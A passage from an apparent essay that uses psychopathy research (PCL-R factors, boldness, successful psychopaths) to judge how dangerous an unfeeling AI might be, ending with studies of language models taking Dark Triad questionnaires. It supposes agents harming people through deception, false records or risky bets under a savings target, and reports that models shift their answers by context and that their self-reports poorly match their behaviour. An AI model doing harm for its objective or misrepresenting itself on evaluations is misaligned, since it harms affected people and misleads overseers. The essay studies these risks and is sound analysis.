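| Meanness | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Disinhibition | 0.24 | 0.32 |

So scales with more meanness or disinhibition were more closely related to sexual aggression, and scales with more boldness were less so. West and colleagues warn that this does not mean bold people are less sexually aggressive. The three percentages always add up to 100, so a scale with more boldness must have less meanness and disinhibition combined, which may be why it is less closely related to sexual aggression. Weiss (2021), in *Interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing*, notes that scholars who consider boldness relevant to psychopathy point to its positive relation with some antisocial behaviour, including violent crime.

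The result for meanness is also less certain than it appears in the table. When West and colleagues left out the studies of child molestation, it was no longer statistically significant, while the results for boldness and disinhibition still were. Even if it holds, it does not show that lacking compassion leads to sexual aggression, because meanness also includes aggression and active exploitation. An AI without feelings would lack compassion, but it would also lack sexual desire and any pleasure in power over a victim.

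West and colleagues also show how much an effect can depend on the comparison group. They found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and sexual homicide, while an earlier meta-analysis by Fox and DeLisi reported 0.71. When a study had no comparison group, Fox and DeLisi compared the killers' scores with typical scores in the general population. Killers differ from the general population in many ways that other prisoners do too, so this comparison makes psychopathy look more specific to killing than it is.

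### Planned and reactive violence

Psychologists distinguish reactive violence, an angry or frightened response to a provocation or threat, from instrumental violence, which serves some further purpose. Someone who kills a witness or beats a shopkeeper to get his money is using instrumental violence. This is the most relevant kind here, because an AI without feelings could not hit someone in a rage.

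Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo (2023), in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, cite Woodworth and Porter (2002) among the evidence that homicides by more psychopathic offenders tend to be more instrumental, meaning that they are a means to some other goal. They add that the violence is also often gratuitous and sadistic, which calculation alone does not explain. A man who kills a witness to avoid prison has no practical reason to torture the witness first. If he does, he probably enjoys it, as many of the high Factor 1 offenders in the German court verdicts seemed to enjoy their crimes.

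A sample of killers can show how psychopaths kill, but not whether they are more likely than other people to kill. For violence in general, Blais and colleagues (2014) combined studies of instrumental and reactive violence and found that psychopathy correlated almost equally with each. West and colleagues report the correlations as 0.36 for instrumental violence and 0.35 for reactive violence. On this evidence, psychopathic people commit more of both kinds of violence than others do, with no marked preference for planned violence.

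The parts of psychopathy may still differ, since Olver and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as evidence that Factor 1 helps to predict instrumental violence. If so, most research understates how relevant Factor 1 is to an AI. Studies usually count all violence together, and much of it is fights and outbursts that an AI without feelings could not have, so Factor 1 might predict planned violence better than these studies suggest.

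### Larsen's review and the replies to it

According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, the PCL-R manual describes psychopaths as extraordinarily dangerous, unlikely to benefit much from treatment, and deficient in their moral dispositions. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed the evidence for all three claims in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* They concluded that checklist scores predict criminal behaviour to a statistically significant degree, but with important limitations. They found no evidence that the scores predict response to treatment or a lack of conscience.

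Larsen later questioned in a book whether courts and prisons should use the diagnosis at all, according to The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025).

Gillespie and colleagues tried to settle the dispute about danger by reviewing existing meta-analyses. They found 33 relevant ones and combined 17 results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people. The average correlation between psychopathy and violence, aggression or reoffending was 0.284. They compare this with correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 for facts such as a person's criminal history, and 0.30 to 0.40 for risk assessment tools. They call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental disorders.

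A correlation of 0.284 means that differences in psychopathy account for about 8 per cent of the differences in dangerousness. If half of a group had high scores and half of the group were violent, about 64 per cent of the high scorers would be violent, compared with 36 per cent of the low scorers. The scores would help predict violence, but the predictions would be wrong for about 36 per cent of the group.

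This reply to Larsen and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Larsen and colleagues reviewed only Hare's checklists, which clinicians rate, and Gillespie and colleagues found a lower correlation for clinicians' ratings (0.21) than for self-report questionnaires (0.335). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire figure may be too high, since the same people often reported both their traits and their aggression. They also rated 21 of the 33 reviews as low in quality, although excluding the low-quality results changed the average little. The two sides agree that psychopathy scores predict crime to some extent, and mainly disagree about whether a moderate effect justifies how courts and prisons use the scores.

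Gillespie and colleagues did not test the claim about conscience, which matters more for the comparison with AI. If the checklist does not pick out people who lack a conscience, a correlation between its scores and violence cannot show whether lacking a conscience makes people more violent. It would then be hard to draw either an alarming or a comforting conclusion about AI from such correlations.

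The PCL-R's use in death penalty cases is also disputed. Some American states consider whether a convicted murderer will be dangerous in future, and in 2020 a group of experts warned against using the PCL-R to predict violence in high-security prisons. Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence* summarises their case. Olver and colleagues replied that the checklist predicts violence in prison about as well as other instruments, but they also oppose basing a life-or-death decision on any single instrument. One of them, Hare, receives royalties from sales of the checklist, as their paper discloses.

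When violence is rare, even a useful predictor makes many mistakes about individuals. Olver and colleagues cite a study of 1,659 convicted killers in Texas, 8.3 per cent of whom committed an assault in prison over an average of 22 months. At that rate, 83 of 1,000 such men would assault someone. Suppose those 83 scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher on the predictor than the other men. If the prison isolated everyone who scored at least one standard deviation above the average of the non-violent men, it would isolate about 170 men. Only about 26 of them would have assaulted anyone, and the prison would miss the other 57 attackers.

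### A reassuring argument about AI

The evidence on the two factors suggests an argument that an AI without feelings is less dangerous than the word "psychopath" implies.

1. Psychopaths are dangerous mainly because of Factor 2.
2. An AI without feelings lacks Factor 2.
3. So an AI without feelings lacks most of what makes psychopaths dangerous.

Cooperman quotes Larsen's description of the serial killer Ted Bundy, which fits this argument quite well. Larsen describes him as having delusions, violent sexual urges, substance misuse, low self-esteem and social awkwardness, although people often think of him as a normal man without guilt. An AI without feelings would have no violent sexual urges. But these urges are not an item in either factor, so the example also suggests that some of the danger comes from outside the checklist.

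The argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who uses the crime rates of psychopathic prisoners to predict how an AI would behave. But both of its premises have problems, and even if they were true, the conclusion would not mean that the AI was safe.

### Does Factor 2 make people dangerous?

The first premise is about causes, but the meta-analyses only measure prediction. This matters especially for Factor 2, which includes past offences. Leistico and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at people's criminal histories, because the checklist already counts those crimes. But past crimes are still part of the score used to predict new ones, and people who have offended often do so again for reasons that may have little to do with impulsiveness. They may still have the same violent friends or the same debts, and the police may watch them more closely.

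Researchers can reduce the overlap by leaving past crime out of the psychopathy measure. *Association between psychopathy and delinquency* (2020), a meta-analysis on young people, used Cooke and Michie's three-factor model for this reason. Outcome measures can have the same problem. West and colleagues found much stronger correlations when a study measured sexual aggression with a risk assessment. These assessments often count other antisocial behaviour and sometimes include psychopathic traits, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same thing twice.

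If Factor 2's predictive power comes largely from past crimes, the argument about AI is much weaker. A newly built AI has no criminal record because it is new, so its clean record doesn't show that it is safe. Evidence that impulsiveness and boredom themselves lead to harm would be reassuring, since an AI without feelings would not have the urges behind them.

Studies that follow people over time could help separate causes from effects, but their results conflict. Gillespie and colleagues cite research in which children with psychopathic tendencies later did more frequent and severe harm, even after accounting for their earlier bad behaviour. Other research suggests that changes in antisocial behaviour tend to cause changes in psychopathic tendencies, rather than the reverse. Gillespie and colleagues think the influence may run in both directions.

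### Harm that the records leave out

Leistico and colleagues counted someone as a reoffender only if legal charges followed. Gillespie and colleagues point out that case files may capture only some of a person's violent and aggressive acts. Skilled liars are probably harder to catch than people who lose their tempers in public, so official records are likely to understate the harm associated with Factor 1 more than the harm associated with Factor 2.

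Olver and colleagues cite a study by Gillard and Rogers (2015) that supports this suspicion. It found that men in jail with moderate to high Factor 1 scores were more successful than others at concealing antisocial behaviour and lowering their scores on several risk assessments. A man who can deceive a trained assessor may also be able to deceive a victim, a neighbour or a parole officer.

Some harm never appears in the records because it is legal. A landlord who frightens elderly tenants into leaving, or a manager who bullies his staff, may do great damage without committing a crime. The studies also mostly measure whether someone offended, and seldom how much harm he did. A man who throws one punch outside a bar is recorded as a violent offender, but a financial adviser who ruins fifty widows has no recorded offence if none of them realise he cheated them.

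These gaps are serious for a comparison with AI, because an AI agent is more likely to resemble the adviser than the man outside the bar. An agent that handles money and correspondence could do harm through misleading letters, unfair prices or false records. Research on assaults and parole violations provides little evidence about these harms.

### Does an AI without feelings lack Factor 2?

The second premise is true of boredom, cravings, temper and juvenile crime. It is less certain for irresponsibility and poor planning, because these depend on an agent's objective and memory as well as its lack of feeling.

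An agent could also lack Factor 2 and still have a reason to do harm. The factory agent pressures its suppliers because this saves money, without feeling bored or angry. So even if the premise is true, it rules out only the usual human motives for harm, and the agent could still have others.

### Prisoners have much the same power

In the maximum-security prison that Olver and colleagues studied, Factor 2 was a poor predictor partly because most of the men scored high on it. Power also varies little among prisoners. They differ in strength and influence, but each has one body, little money and guards who can lock him up. A study of prisoners therefore cannot show how much more harm a person would do if he could make thousands of payments an hour or run a city's water supply.

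Factor 2 traits might predict harm much less well in an AI than in a person. A chess engine has none of these traits and no power outside the game, so it hurts nobody. An agent that controls the medicine stocks of many hospitals might also have none, yet one badly chosen aim could lead it to harm more people than any prisoner in these studies did.

Power may also change how Factor 2 relates to harm. Impulsive people offend often, but they also tend to get caught, and a man who attacks someone in front of witnesses may spend the next ten years in prison, where he can do less damage. An agent that plans well and can wait for an opportunity would not have this weakness. Although patience goes with fewer offences among prisoners, it could make the harm larger and harder to stop in an agent with wide access and a harmful aim.

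## Boldness and the successful psychopath

Boldness is the trait in the triarchic model of psychopathy that looks most like a strength. It includes calm under stress, which a person needs, along with patience, to wait years for the right moment to commit a fraud. Many descriptions of the successful psychopath, the callous but self-controlled type to which Nerantzi compares AI, include boldness.

### What boldness consists of

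Pasion and colleagues list nine components of boldness. Some concern other people, some a person's own emotions and some danger.

| Area | Components | What a fearless being might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | social dominance; persuasiveness; social assurance | a wish to lead; skill with words |
| Emotions | resilience to stress; self-confidence; optimism | a high opinion of itself; hopeful expectations |
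| Danger | courage; intrepidness; tolerance for uncertainty | any attraction to danger |

*Formulation of a Measurement Model for the Boldness Construct of Psychopathy* describes how researchers used answers from 1,791 people to develop nine boldness scales with 130 statements in total. The 19 boldness statements in the TriPM are a short version of these scales. Many other studies use "fearless dominance", a score from the Psychopathic Personality Inventory questionnaire. The score combines influence over other people, immunity to stress and fearlessness.

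In ordinary terms, a bold person is mostly a calm extravert. In the studies that Pauli and colleagues summarise, boldness correlated positively with extraversion (0.36 to 0.74) and negatively with neuroticism (−0.43 to −0.73). Being sociable and unworried is not usually considered a sign of a disorder, so some psychologists doubt that boldness should count towards one.

### Does boldness belong to psychopathy?

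Miller and Lynam (2011), in *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, pooled 61 samples to find out what correlates with fearless dominance, one of the questionnaire's two main scores. It correlated only weakly with other measures of psychopathy and had almost no relation to antisocial behaviour or substance abuse. Bold people were less anxious and depressed, more cheerful, and keener on excitement. The other main score, self-centred impulsivity, was a much better measure of psychopathy. Miller and Lynam concluded that fearless dominance mainly measures good adjustment. They also regretted that researchers often leave out the questionnaire's coldheartedness scale, which belongs to neither main score. That scale would be the most relevant one for a comparison with an unfeeling machine.

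Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*, replied that this reasoning is nearly circular, because if psychopathy is harmful by definition, no helpful trait can count as part of it. They compared psychopathy with hypomania, a milder form of mania, which can bring confidence and energy as well as trouble. On one hypomania questionnaire, a group of statements about success and overcoming fear correlated with hypomanic symptoms at 0.26 and with well-being at 0.29. Few psychologists would remove those statements from the questionnaire just because happy people agree with them.

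The comparison shows that a trait can be helpful and still belong to a disorder. To show that boldness belongs to psychopathy, Lilienfeld and colleagues used an old distinction between primary psychopaths, who have little anxiety, guilt or empathy, and secondary psychopaths, who are anxious and impulsive but can feel guilt. Hicks and colleagues studied prisoners who counted as psychopaths on the PCL-R and found that the emotionally stable ones scored much higher on fearless dominance than the aggressive ones (*d* = 0.88). Poythress and colleagues studied offenders with antisocial personality disorder and found that primary psychopaths scored higher than secondary ones (0.58) and higher than offenders who were not psychopaths (0.73).

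The result from Hicks and colleagues is weaker than it looks because they sorted the prisoners by their answers to a personality questionnaire, then estimated fearless dominance from the same questionnaire. The groups were therefore likely to differ on it. Poythress and colleagues also used anxiety to sort their offenders. But primary psychopaths in their data still scored higher on influence over other people when that scale was taken by itself (0.55 and 0.64), and the researchers had not used it for sorting.

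Lilienfeld and colleagues also quote Cleckley, who wrote that the typical psychopath looks happy and well-adjusted. They admit that clinical tradition can be wrong, but the quotation shows that boldness has long been part of the concept of psychopathy.

A related argument is that boldness separates psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder. Venables, Hall and Patrick (2014), in *Differentiating psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder*, found that meanness and disinhibition were related to both conditions, while boldness was related only to psychopathy, chiefly its interpersonal side. Wall, Wygant and Sellbom reached the same conclusion in *Boldness explains a key difference between psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder*. The difference is partly due to how psychologists defined the two conditions. The PCL-R includes charm and grandiosity, which are not among the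 criteria for antisocial personality disorder, so a trait that goes with charm would be expected to predict only psychopathy.

Later evidence has mostly favoured the critics. *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier*, which reviews the controversy, gives correlations of 0.06 to 0.39 between boldness and other psychopathy measures. It also reports that meta-analyses found weak or no relations with crime and violence, and strong ones with happiness and self-esteem. Defenders of boldness respond to the low correlations by arguing that Hare developed his checklist among prisoners, so it may give too little weight to strengths that keep people out of prison.

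Boldness can also be harmful. *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* (Carvalho, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 862 Brazilian adults who volunteered through social media, nearly nine in ten of them women. With the other two traits held constant, bolder people reported less distress and fear but more antisocial behaviour and more problems with drugs or alcohol. Meanness predicted none of these. The typical participant reported less than one antisocial act out of a possible nine, so the finding on antisocial behaviour concerns mild misconduct.

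The DSM contains a compromise in its section for proposals that need more research. A clinician can add "with psychopathic features" to a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder if the person is also unusually sociable, attention-seeking and free of anxiety. Boldness then describes one kind of antisocial person but isn't required for the diagnosis. This seems about right, since there is a good case both that boldness helps to describe the people Cleckley wrote about (Lilienfeld and colleagues) and that it contributes little to what makes psychopaths dangerous (Miller and Lynam).

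### Would an AI without feelings be bold?

The psychologist David Lykken thought that fearlessness was the source of psychopathy. *Psychopathy and Pride* explains that he believed it produces dominance, risk-taking and persuasiveness, which can lead to heroism or to crime depending on influences such as warm parenting. An AI without feelings would have no fear, so it would be very bold if fearlessness produced these traits in anything that had it.

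A fearless person takes risks because he wants something. Many people would like to win more arguments, be admired by strangers or drive too fast, but fear of failure or injury holds them back. Without that fear, they would be freer to act on those wants. An AI without feelings has no such wants, so its lack of fear would not lead it to take risks. A fire-fighting robot has neither fear nor a liking for danger, and it enters a burning building because somebody sent it.

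An AI's willingness to take risks depends on how it scores outcomes. Suppose a program can choose between £50 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing.

| How the program scores a sum of money | Certain £50 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum itself | 50 | 50 | either |
| The square root of the sum | 7.1 | 5 | the certain £50 |
| The square of the sum | 2,500 | 5,000 | the gamble |

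The program that uses square roots would even take a guaranteed £26 over the gamble, as a very anxious person might, while the one that uses squares looks like a thrill-seeker. Neither feels anything, and a programmer could turn one into the other by changing a single line.

A chess engine is calm, and losing its queen does not change how it plays. Its sacrifices can look daring, but it makes them because it has calculated that they improve its chances of winning. Some engines have had a setting called "contempt", which makes them avoid draws against opponents they are expected to beat. A higher setting makes the engine play more riskily. The engine has no social dominance or social assurance, because it does not take part in social interactions.

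An assistant without feelings has more of the social side of boldness. It is never shy with strangers, it stays composed when someone insults it, and experiments have shown that such systems can be effective at persuasion. But it tends to give way to users, which is the opposite of dominance. Because it learned from human text, it could also write like a terrified person if a user asked it to.

The agent that runs a factory for months would deal with an angry supplier without feeling nervous. How much risk it took would depend on its objective. Suppose its owners give it credit only if it reaches a savings target, and on the last day it is £8,000 short. It might bet on steel prices if that gave it a one in ten chance of closing the gap, even if the bet lost money on average. If they judged it by total savings instead, it would refuse the bet.

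Calm is therefore the one part of boldness that an AI would have simply because it has no feelings. Calling it resilience is a slight overstatement, because resilience means withstanding stress and the AI never has any.

### Who counts as a successful psychopath?

The terms "subclinical", "successful" and "corporate" are often used for the same people, but they mean different things. A subclinical psychopath has some of the traits but not the full disorder. A successful one has achieved something, or at least stayed out of prison. A corporate one works in a company. An uncaught swindler might be successful and score well over Hare's cutoff for psychopathy, while a cold, unemployed man could be subclinical without having achieved anything.

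The idea of the successful psychopath is as old as modern research on psychopathy. According to Knowable Magazine, Cleckley's descriptions included people who could control the worst of their behaviour. In the 1970s, the psychologist Cathy Widom looked for such people outside prison by advertising for adventurous types in Boston's underground newspapers. Another illustration is Yeo-Thomas, a British wartime spy who, according to the Association for Psychological Science, inspired the character of James Bond. He was brave and a famous seducer, which shows boldness but is little evidence that he lacked a conscience.

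Early studies counted a psychopath as successful if he had avoided conviction, so success depended partly on luck and on how thoroughly the police investigated. Later researchers wanted the definition to include some positive achievement as well, but they haven't agreed on which. In *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, Persson and Lilienfeld (2019) complained that researchers had made little progress in defining or measuring success. Six years later, *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale* still described the subject as poorly understood.

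### Three explanations of success

One explanation is that successful psychopaths have a milder form of the disorder. This fits the evidence in *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* that psychopathic traits vary by degree. If it is right, successful psychopaths should score lower than other psychopaths on every trait. PsyPost's *Is the successful psychopath a myth or reality* describes a study that compared the PCL-R scores of convicted and unconvicted people with psychopathic traits. The convicted group scored higher on some traits, including charm and guiltlessness, but lower on others. This counts against the explanation, though the study had only 29 participants.

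Successful psychopaths may instead have the same traits as unsuccessful ones, but something else, such as self-control or money, changes how the traits show. *Evaluation of the moderated-expression and differential configuration hypotheses* (Sellbom, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested this. In the study, mean people were more likely to be criminal if they were also disinhibited, misused drugs or alcohol, or processed emotion abnormally. Personal income appeared to protect bold people from criminality.

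The result for disinhibition seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Kennealy and colleagues, who found that the two PCL-R factors do not amplify each other's effect on violence. A 2025 study of 1,330 young offenders suggests how both could be right. *Does Executive Functioning Moderate the Association Between Psychopathic Traits and Antisocial Behavior* measured self-control with the kind of ink-colour test that Pasion and colleagues used. Weak self-control strengthened the link between psychopathic traits and property crime, but not the link with violence (also reported in PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality and weak impulse control pair up*). If this pattern holds, good self-control weakens the link between a cold character and theft, which is mildly reassuring because theft and fraud are among the crimes one would most expect of callous people who can control themselves.

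The remaining explanation is that successful psychopaths have a different mixture of traits, with plenty of boldness and little disinhibition. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* offers this as an interpretation of its finding that psychopathic traits went with denser grey matter in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in self-control. The researchers call the support preliminary. More direct descriptions come from a 2010 survey, in which American lawyers, psychologists and professors were asked whether they had ever known a successful psychopath. Respondents who had known one described someone more disciplined and ambitious than the usual psychopath, as Young (2020) explains in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*. The survey relied on people's memories of acquaintances they had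 already decided were psychopaths, so it may reflect the stereotype as much as the acquaintances themselves.

Research on prisoners somewhat supports the idea that coldness and self-control can go together. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found that prisoners with higher Factor 1 scores were better at inhibiting verbal responses, while those with more antisocial histories did worse on tests of inhibition. So even among men in prison, the traits an AI without feelings is most likely to share do not seem to come with poor self-control.

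An AI without feelings does not fit the milder-form explanation, because it lacks guilt and compassion completely. It fits the mixture explanation better because it has no urges to control, although a successful psychopath with strong impulses would have to arrive at that mixture by restraining them.

### Seven years of young offenders

In *What makes a "successful" psychopath?*, Lasko and Chester (2021) proposed that some psychopathic people develop extra self-control that compensates for their antisocial impulses. They tracked changes in self-control using data on 1,354 American adolescents who had committed serious offences at ages 14 to 17. Every six months for seven years, the adolescents answered questions about their psychopathic traits, their impulse control, how well they suppressed aggression and any crimes since the last round. Lasko and Chester called those who did not reoffend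 "successful".

Adolescents who were more grandiose and manipulative at the start of the study later improved faster in impulse control and the suppression of aggression. Ellwood (2021) reports in *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates 'successful' from 'unsuccessful' psychopaths* that the link with impulse control was nearly twice as strong among those who did not reoffend as among those who did, and the link with suppression of aggression was more than twice as strong. The pattern held when the researchers, Lasko and Chester, changed the number of new offences that counted as failure, and when they used school enrolment as the measure of success.

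Lasko and Chester write that even the successful psychopathic adolescents ended up with less self-control than their less psychopathic peers, despite their faster improvement. Part of the steep rise may have come from a low starting point, because someone with very poor control at 15 has more room to improve. The adolescents also reported their own self-control and offending. A manipulative teenager has reasons to claim that he has calmed down and stopped offending, and if some of them lied about both, the lies would produce the same pattern.

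"Success" here also means much less than it does in articles about ruthless executives. An adolescent convicted of assault who spends the next seven years unemployed but out of trouble counts as a success. The study is good evidence that people with psychopathic traits can develop more self-control, but it provides little evidence about people who never lacked it.

### Psychopathic traits in companies

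The best-known figure about corporate psychopaths, 3.9 per cent, comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which assessed 203 people whom seven companies had chosen for management training. The average PCL-R score was only about 3.6 out of 40, but eight people scored 30 or more. The usual estimate for the general population is that about 1 per cent would score that high. Psychopathic managers tended to get good ratings from their companies for communication, creativity and strategic thinking, and poor ones for teamwork, management skill and results.

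With only eight cases in a sample of this size, the true rate among such managers could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent. People companies pick for promotion are also not typical of their staff.

The figure also fits the comparison with AI less well than it seems to. Nobody can reach 30 on Factor 1 traits alone, so these eight managers must have had considerable impulsivity, irresponsibility or early behavior problems, and would not be subclinical psychopaths in Nerantzi's sense. The cold planners with clean records she has in mind would have scored below 30, among the other 195 managers.

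*In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) discusses why companies might promote people with psychopathic traits. Confidence, charm and a readiness to take risks look much alike in a talented leader and a psychopath, so an interviewer can mistake one for the other. If this happened often, such people should reach leadership positions more easily than others.

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) checked this in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* by pooling 92 samples. People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. They also showed less transformational leadership, which means inspiring people with a vision and helping them develop. This goes against earlier research, cited in *Psychopathy and Pride*, that linked psychopathic traits with that style.

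The averages combine different results for men and women, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. In men, psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive relation to both becoming a leader and being effective as one. In women, they had almost no relation to becoming a leader and a negative relation to effectiveness. Landay and Harms suggest that people penalise women for behaviour they accept from men. If so, the effectiveness ratings partly reflect the raters' prejudices and are a doubtful guide to how well a leader does the job.

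Landay and colleagues concluded that worries about psychopathic leaders may be overblown. In their later account for general readers, Landay and Harms are more concerned. They think the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but point out that companies are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies and that leaders have a great deal of power. These views are compatible because a few dangerous leaders would hardly affect an average.

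### Harm by callous people who plan well

None of these studies measured how much harm successful psychopaths do. Leadership ratings record whether colleagues think a manager does the job well, so a manager who raised profits by cheating pensioners could get excellent ratings. Sellbom and colleagues write that "relatively little actual science exists" on what makes psychopathic people succeed, and there is even less on how their success harms others.

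Some callous people apparently do little visible harm. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* identified adolescents who stayed cold and unemotional over time but had few conduct problems. They had low anxiety and seldom reacted aggressively, and the researchers describe them as a low-risk group. They matter for the comparison with AI because they show that coldness can last for years without regular misbehaviour. But conduct problems are mostly things that parents and teachers notice, such as fighting or stealing, so a measure of them might miss a cold adolescent who spreads a damaging rumour and lets someone else take the blame.

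Criminal records miss many skilled liars, and so do studies of volunteers, since someone hiding a fraud has little reason to answer detailed questions about his character. *Successful Psychopathy*, a review by Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith, found little rigorous evidence that psychopathic traits lead to success. The traits may rarely lead to success, or researchers may seldom reach the people who succeed because of them.

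The closest human comparison for an AI is therefore also the one with the least evidence. No one knows how often people who are callous, calm and good at planning do serious harm, so their rate can't be used to estimate an AI's. The studies do suggest that callous people commit less ordinary crime if they have self-control. One likely reason is that successful people have a salary, a reputation and their freedom to lose. An AI without feelings values none of these for its own sake, so the prospect of a fine or a ruined reputation would restrain it only if either would interfere with its goal.

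## Psychopathy tests given to language models

Few studies cover callous people who plan well, so testing AI systems directly may be more useful. Researchers have done this since at least 2022, mostly by giving language models questionnaires designed for people. A chess engine can't answer a questionnaire, so the results concern systems like the assistant.

### How a language model takes a personality test

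A researcher shows the model a statement about character and asks it to pick one of five answers, from "disagree" to "agree". The researcher scores the answers from 1 to 5 and averages the scores for each trait. A person who answers honestly draws on memories of what he has done and felt. A language model usually has no such memories, so its answer depends on what it learned from human writing about personality and from its training as an assistant.

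Small changes in a question can change a model's answer. For example, a model may favour whichever option comes first. To deal with this, *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) averaged the results over every possible order of the five options. Models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models often agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

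Most tests of psychopathy in models come from work on the Dark Triad, psychologists' name for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Narcissism is grandiosity and a sense of entitlement, and Machiavellianism is cynical, patient manipulation. The usual questionnaire is the Short Dark Triad, which has nine statements for each trait.

### The first scores

Li and colleagues gave the Short Dark Triad to five models and compared them with average scores from ten studies of people.

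| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| Human average | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

GPT-3 scored above the human average for psychopathy, but it may have been answering almost at random because it had no special training in following instructions. Random answers would average 3, and GPT-3 also scored between 2.93 and 3.30 on all five traits of an ordinary personality test. People average about 2 on psychopathy because they reject most of the statements, so a system that can't follow the test will look more psychopathic than they do.

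Later OpenAI models scored lower on psychopathy but stayed above the human average on the other two traits. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that all but one model scored at or below the human norm for psychopathy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Mixtral scored below the human average on the three traits combined, while the other models' answers were much less consistent.

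### What the psychopathy statements cover

*Assessing the nature of large language models* explains how the Short Dark Triad separates psychopathy from Machiavellianism. Machiavellian people plan ahead, form alliances and look after their reputations, while psychopathic people are callous, reckless and impulsive. The nine psychopathy statements fit this description. They concern revenge on authorities, nasty payback, danger, being out of control, meanness, making enemies regret what they did, trouble with the law, casual sex, and saying anything to get one's way, but none mentions guilt or remorse.

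If an assistant without feelings answered truthfully, it would score close to the minimum, for much the same reasons it would score low on Factor 2 of Hare's checklist. The low score would not show that it had anything like a conscience.

The questionnaire also spreads the traits of the calm, calculating psychopath whom Nerantzi compares with AI across different scales. His callousness counts partly towards psychopathy, but his patience and planning count towards Machiavellianism. A test of her comparison should therefore include the Machiavellianism score, and in Li and colleagues' results the models look worse on that score than on psychopathy.

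Longer questionnaires also mix traits. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale has 64 statements, including "My friends would say that I am a warm person" and "I never miss appointments". Its designers meant it to measure four groups of traits much like the four facets of Hare's checklist, so researchers could give a model a separate score for each group. None of the studies described here does this. There also seems to be no published test of language models on the three triarchic traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measures a trait called boldness, but defines it as giving original, confident and opinionated answers, which has little to do with fearlessness.

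### Scores that depend on the situation

Popa and colleagues used a test written for language models. For each Dark Triad trait, it describes about 1,000 everyday situations and offers four responses to each, two of which fit a high level of the trait. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, after telling them that their answers were private and nobody would judge them. Most models gave almost no psychopathic answers, though Mistral Large 3 gave noticeably more. Machiavellian answers were the most common.

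The researchers then gave the same questions with different introductions. When the test was presented as part of a job application to a psychological treatment centre, all seven models gave fewer psychopathic answers. When it was for a senior post that involved decisions harmful to staff, most models gave more Machiavellian and narcissistic answers, but psychopathic answers rose in some models and stayed level or fell in others. Neither introduction told the models how to answer, but in a further experiment the researchers explicitly asked for a ruthless profile. Machiavellianism and narcissism then rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models, and psychopathy also rose a great deal in several of them.

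Popa and colleagues call these shifts "faking", by analogy with job applicants who exaggerate their virtues. The analogy is imperfect because an applicant who fakes has a character that his answers misrepresent, while a model may have no settled character apart from how it responds to different instructions, and the promise of privacy was one of those instructions. Psychopathic prisoners tend to describe themselves accurately when their answers have no consequences, but there is no good reason to assume that promising a model privacy makes its answers more accurate.

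### Whether the answers match what models do

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five personality traits, then set them tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 per cent of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable, but had no detectable effect on how readily it gave in to a user's opinion.

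Human personality traits may be the wrong ones to ask a model about. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 statements about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers. Twenty-five models rated themselves on each statement 30 times, and 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The models' self-ratings were very consistent but hardly matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. The match was somewhat better for wordiness (0.40), though even that result is uncertain with only 25 models.

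Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They therefore asked 11 models about their intentions in specific tasks, such as whether they meant to be careful in a card game. On three of the four tasks, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do (a correlation of 0.40), provided the task followed in the same conversation. On the fourth, which measured stereotyping, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias.

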